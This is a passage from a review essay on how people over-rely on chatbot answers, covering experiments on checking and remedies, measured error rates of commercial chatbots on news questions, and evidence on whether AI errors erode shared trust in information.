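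Some of these links are nearly automatic, because Liu and colleagues measured over-reliance in the summary and travel tasks by counting the planted errors left in the finished text, and anyone who pastes whole paragraphs will usually paste the errors too. The 15-minute limit may also have pushed people into copying, whatever they thought of the chatbot. The logs of nine people in the survival task are more informative. These people noticed a problem and paused for a long time, but they took their doubts to the chatbot itself, with questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and then accepted its wrong ranking. One participant reported disagreeing with the chatbot and discussing the reasons until "it convinced me".

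Unlike most of the experiments in the previous section, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) let people consult any source, and it recorded the web addresses they visited. The 199 participants answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, with a chatbot that got three of them right. They still over-relied on the chatbot, even though checking was easy. Some people checked every answer and others checked none, and how much they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on anything in the answers. A warm conversational style made people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong.

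People who consulted a second AI system were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. Participants chose their own sources, so the difference may be due to the people rather than the sources. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online about false news articles made people more likely to rate them as true. People can therefore keep a false belief even when they have the chance to check it, and even after they do.

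### Doubting, checking and relying

Blanchard and colleagues offer a useful way to compare remedies by separating doubting an answer (recognising that it may be wrong) from checking it against another source and from relying on it in a decision. The pilots who shut down an engine knew in principle that the message could mislead them, but relied on it. Someone can also check an answer and miss the error, or reject it without checking. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list bear on reliance, but only two examined doubt. So when a remedy fails, it is often unclear whether people never doubted the answer or doubted it and did nothing.

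General warnings are the easiest remedy to apply and have the weakest record. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026), medical students made diagnoses using ChatGPT, with or without the standard notice that it can make mistakes. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the notice did not change how much students followed ChatGPT's advice. This is not very surprising, since a notice that applies equally to every answer gives no reason to doubt a particular one.

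Bo and colleagues (2025) tested three remedies for over-reliance on 400 people, who answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. The remedies were a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting of the words the model was least certain about, and advice that left the final answer for people to work out. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task. But they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad, which implies that people also became warier of right answers. In some conditions, participants became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the model's advice.

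A fall in over-reliance is therefore not enough to show that a remedy works. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 times in 100 and users accept every answer. A remedy that makes them reject a fifth of all answers, right or wrong, prevents two errors but discards 18 correct answers. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how harmful the errors are and on what people do after rejecting an answer, since those who then look it up successfully lose only time.

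Remedies that give people information about a particular answer have worked better. Kim and colleagues (2025) varied whether a chatbot's answers to factual questions came with explanations and links to sources. Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Source links reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did visible inconsistencies within an explanation. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that links make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping people check it.

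Expressing uncertainty can also help if it matches the model's accuracy. Kidd and Birhane argued that chatbots mislead partly because they never signal doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues (2025) reworded models' explanations to match the models' confidence, people became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) told people where an AI system tended to fail, which improved both error detection and reliance in three kinds of task.

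Even so, expressing uncertainty and giving people access to other sources may not undo all the harm. In an earlier experiment, Kim and colleagues (2024) had people answer medical questions with an AI search engine that sometimes expressed uncertainty, and let them check other sources. Yazan and colleagues report that web searches reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but that people with the AI checked less than people without it and were less accurate overall.

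The most demanding remedies make people stop and think before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such exercises on 214 people, who reviewed an AI-written plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

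People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts and people who considered a failed step accepted the most, which was the only statistically significant difference in over-reliance. Neither exercise clearly reduced over-reliance compared with the "Proceed" button, so the abstract's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is too strong. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected sound drafts. Participants nonetheless considered the failed-step exercise more helpful, which is a reason not to judge such remedies by how useful people find them.

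A second analysis in the same paper adjusted for differences between people and tasks. It appears to show that looking for assumptions roughly halved the odds of a correct judgment. But it also appears to show that people did better on faulty drafts than on sound ones, when the raw figures show the opposite. The statistical model may have been set up to predict wrong judgments instead of right ones. If so, the analysis would suggest that looking for assumptions helped, but the published results are not enough to confirm this.

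### Correcting a false answer afterwards

All these remedies act before someone accepts an answer. Kidd and Birhane's more worrying claim was that a false belief from a chatbot is hard to undo. Spearing and colleagues (2025) studied two ways to counter AI-generated misinformation: discrediting AI as a source beforehand and debunking the specific claims. Blanchard and colleagues report that the advance warning lowered people's general trust in AI as an information source but did not significantly reduce the misinformation's influence on their reasoning.

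That result bears on both the second and third links in the original claim. It suggests that public warnings could make people trust AI less without making them less misinformed by it. People may agree that AI is generally unreliable and still find a particular article convincing, much as the pilots agreed that one message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Kidd and Birhane could be right even if debunking works, because a correction can weaken a false belief and still do less than the same information would have done earlier. Comparing an advance warning with a later debunking does not isolate the effect of timing, since the warning is about the source and the debunking is about the claim. A direct test would give some people a correction before they saw a chatbot's false answer, give others the same correction after they had accepted the answer, and question both groups again some weeks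 later.

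## Everyday use and trust in shared information

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided how often the chatbot would be wrong. In ordinary use, the error rate depends on the product and the question. Published rates for commercial chatbots vary widely, in large part because testers counted different things as errors.

### How often commercial chatbots are wrong

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is one of the largest international tests of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%. The most common problem, in 31% of answers, was sourcing, such as a link that didn't support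 the claim. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation, affected 20%, so the 45% figure overstates the share of false answers. The raters also had a possible conflict of interest, because they worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their content.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested only factual accuracy. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. Four of the six scored between 90% and 96%, and GPT-5 scored 85%. When the researchers removed the answer options in a one-day check, scores fell by 16–17% on average. When questions contained a subtle false premise, as questions from people who misremember a story often do, models that had scored 88–96% scored between 19% and 70%.

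Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports much worse results, with at least one factual error in about 30% of 12,542 answers. The rate ranged from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok, and Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) puts it at nearly 36% for questions about elections. Forum AI sells no chatbot but does promote its own benchmark, and its AI judges agreed with its experts only 86% of the time, so many of the verdicts may be wrong. Even so, the 30% rate is compatible with the high scores on single facts. If an answer makes 18 separate claims and each is 98% likely to be right, the chance of at least one error is about 30%.

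Trends are also easy to misread. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. But the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year, so the share they answered without repeating the falsehood also rose, from 51% to 65%. In August 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported that ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time, but that test used different claims, so its figure cannot be used to extend the trend.

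The effect of false chatbot answers also depends on what people would otherwise have read. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers asked six chatbots and four search engines two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question in each pair assumed that the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left a falsehood wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. This was despite a lenient standard for search, in which a page passed if even one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood, whichever link a user might have clicked. The AI summaries that now appear above search results did worse than the results below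 them.

Those summaries probably reach more people than any chatbot. Google says its AI Overviews reach over 2 billion people, many of whom never chose to ask an AI anything. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split the overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, at least in the text the researchers could retrieve. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the 11% total measures how often claims lack support from their cited pages, not how often they are false.

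None of these teams drew a random sample of what people ask chatbots, so nobody yet knows what share of everyday answers is false. News is a small part of the total. The EBU and BBC cite a Reuters Institute survey of 48 countries in which 7% of people used AI assistants for news each week. Suzgun and colleagues cite a US survey in which about half of those who got news from chatbots said they had seen information they believed was inaccurate. People can report only the errors they noticed, however.

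### How often people check

To notice an error, users usually have to check another source. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults for the Pew Research Center in March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked a source cited in it on only about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% when there was no overview. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits with an overview and 16% of visits without one.

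Searches that trigger an overview differ from other searches, but the gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the query and for differences between people. A randomised field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite provides better evidence that the overviews themselves reduce clicking. Overviews in that experiment cut clicks on unpaid results by 38% without making users more satisfied.

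The 1% figure understates how often people check. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the next page a person visited and only the first three sources in each overview. The figure also excludes anyone who confirmed a summary by opening an ordinary result, and many searches need no confirmation. But Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, found little clicking even when they asked people to judge whether answers were accurate. The 12 students in their study used nine chatbots, clicked on references at most about 12% of the time, and were mostly satisfied with the answers.

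People describe their own habits quite differently. Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users for *Verification Without Distrust*, and 68.0% said they always verify factual content. Most were students, many in computing or engineering, recruited through technology-oriented online communities, so they may really check more than the average person. The question probably raised the figure too. It asked what kinds of output people "always verify" and let them tick several, so someone might tick "factual content" to mean only that facts are the sort of thing they check.

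Self-reports and browsing records also measure different things. Someone who reads 100 AI answers in a month, acts on three and looks up only those three can truthfully claim to check every answer before acting on it, while a browsing log shows a checking rate of 3%. Memory would widen the gap, since people are more likely to remember looking up a drug interaction than glancing at a summary and moving on. Some people do check everything. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants consulted a source other than AI on all six questions and 63 did so on none, so an average rate would describe few of them.

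### Distrust, disagreement and shared error

The claim that chatbot errors weaken shared trust in information combines three possible outcomes that don't necessarily occur together. People might come to distrust common sources such as newspapers, they might stop agreeing on facts, or many of them might adopt the same false belief.

Barbara Massing, director general of the German broadcaster DW, warned in DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that if 45% of AI answers have issues, people will eventually "not know what they should believe anymore". But errors would only cause this distrust if people noticed them, and people who almost never open a cited source will miss most of them.

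Trust in news could fall even while people trust chatbots too much, because people may blame news sources for chatbots' errors. The EBU and BBC report a separate BBC survey in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Yet 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI news summary contained errors. Respondents held both the AI company and the news brand responsible. This is the most direct evidence linking chatbot errors to distrust of a shared source, but respondents were predicting how they would react to a hypothetical error. People who actually found one might blame only the chatbot or soon forget about it.

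People can also stop visiting a shared source that they still trust. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI Overviews cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Those readers may still trust Wikipedia and may be reading a summary of it. If publishers lose enough income this way, the supply of reliable reporting could eventually shrink, which would do harm even if every AI summary were accurate.

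Mistakes are harder to correct when everyone relies on the same source. Suppose a million people look up the same fact, and every source they might use has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they use many independent sources, about 100,000 of them will be misinformed, often in different ways, and most of the people they talk to can correct them. If they all use one system that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 90% chance that nobody is misinformed and a 10% chance that everybody is. The expected number of false beliefs is the same in both cases, but if the shared system is wrong, none of the million people can correct the others.

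Real chatbots are some way from that extreme. Suzgun and colleagues found that different chatbots used markedly different sources to answer questions about the same events, which they call a form of fragmentation. This suggests people may disagree on facts depending on which chatbot they use. On the other hand, all the models did worst on questions in Hindi, partly because they drew on English-language pages that gave different details from the Hindi reports. Readers of different local outlets could therefore get the same English-language version of a local story from chatbots.

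### Careless speech and the sceptics

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue that language models could gradually damage shared knowledge through "careless speech", meaning answers that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain small inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They worry more about these answers than about blatant fabrications. A subtle mistake can convince experts as well as laypeople, then spread into teaching, research and public debate, where such mistakes accumulate. Models are also more likely to repeat what appears most often in their training text, so qualifications and minority views tend to drop out. Wachter and colleagues therefore expect knowledge to become more uniform as well as less accurate.

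Current chatbots make errors of this kind in tests. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. No chatbot repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Someone in Scotland who is given a rule that applies only in England has no particular reason to doubt it.

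Such findings establish that careless speech exists, but not that it degrades shared knowledge. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that its long-term effects are extremely hard to identify, and that the link between model outputs and users' beliefs needs more research. Their argument also needs a comparison with newspapers, textbooks and search results, which oversimplify too. Chatbots degrade shared knowledge only if they oversimplify more, or if their mistakes are harder to correct.

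Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but there was already far more of it than anyone could read, and demand limits its influence. Most people see little misinformation, and the minority who want it can easily find it. More realistic fakes would add little because crude ones already satisfy that minority. There was also little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals makes them far more persuasive.

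The sceptics' point about the lack of demand for falsehoods is a good answer to worries about propaganda, but it only partly answers the argument about careless speech. When the consumer group Which? asked how to trace a lost pension, ChatGPT recommended a service that no longer exists. Someone asking that isn't looking for misinformation, so a lack of demand for it doesn't protect them. The sceptics' more general point, that the importance of a new source of errors depends on how much people use it and what it replaces, still applies.

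### Do chatbots leave people better informed?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran randomised trials with 2,858 people to compare chatbots with the internet searches they replace (Luettgau et al., 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). Talking to a chatbot about political issues increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones about as much as searching the internet did. Any mistakes the chatbots made did not cancel out what people learned. An average gain could still hide an occasional error that many users share, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that asking chatbots about politics generally leaves people misinformed.

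Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs that people picked up elsewhere. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a version of GPT-4 argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the truth, so the result shows what a chatbot can do when given that task. A chatbot instructed to mislead could presumably persuade people too, as the experiments with planted errors suggest.

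General judgment seems harder to teach. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that took people through fact-checking step by step, using real photographs with false captions. The study included about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Immediately afterwards, they were slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A week later, without the chatbot, the advantage was gone, and the group had declined relative to people who had received no correction, most sharply in India and Singapore.

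Jaidka and colleagues also cite an experiment with 894 people in the United States and India in which some got political information from a chatbot and others read the same content as a list. The chatbot group felt they had learned more but were worse at recognising misinformation. Since the content was the same, the conversation itself may have made people overconfident, which more accurate answers would not fix.

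### Direct evidence on trust

The source on media trust that Weidinger and colleagues cited in 2021 is a study of fake news sites, not chatbots. *Misinformation in Action* (Ognyanova and colleagues, 2020) combined surveys with browsing records from around the 2018 US midterm elections, four years before ChatGPT. People who had visited these deliberately misleading sites trusted the mainstream media less. But conservatives and moderates who had visited them trusted political institutions more, at a time when Republicans held the presidency. The study was observational, so other differences between visitors and non-visitors may explain part of the result.

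A field experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* gives stronger causal evidence, though again not about chatbot errors. In February and March 2025, Campante, Durante and colleagues randomly gave 17,199 readers one of two picture quizzes (*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, 2026). One group tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones and got 28% right on average. The other named the countries where pictures were taken and got 88% right.

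The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in every outlet and platform the researchers asked about, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but by only about 0.05 standard deviations on average. An earlier version of the paper (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reported a fall of 0.1. Yet readers who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often over the next three days. Five months later, about 3% of those the researchers could track had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the other group.

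Campante and colleagues explain this with a model. If fakes make every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper loses less reliability than the rest, readers can trust it a little less and still need it more. On that account, a survey that finds falling trust in news does not show that people are abandoning common sources. The result may not apply far beyond this group, however, since 94% of the participants already subscribed to the newspaper and rated their trust in it near the top of the scale. People without such a source might respond to the same quiz by trusting nothing. The effect on attitudes may also have been brief, since the two groups were about equally concerned about misinformation in a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026.

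Trends in trust are a poor substitute for experiments like this. According to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, 40% of people across the countries it surveys said they trusted most news most of the time, the same as in 2023 and 2024. These figures show no collapse in trust while chatbot use grew enormously, but chatbots could still have lowered trust while something else raised it. Even a fall in trust would have been hard to attribute to chatbots, because elections, wars, social media, deliberate AI fakes or the conduct of news organisations could also have caused it. Comparing heavy chatbot users with everyone else would not settle the question, since people who already distrust newspapers may be the most likely to ask a chatbot instead.

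Researchers would need one group to see more AI answers than another for some reason other than people's own choices. The field experiment on clicks that Xu and colleagues cite did this by assigning exposure to AI Overviews at random. If researchers ran such an experiment for months and then asked both groups which sources they trust and which facts they accept, they could measure distrust, disagreement and shared error separately.
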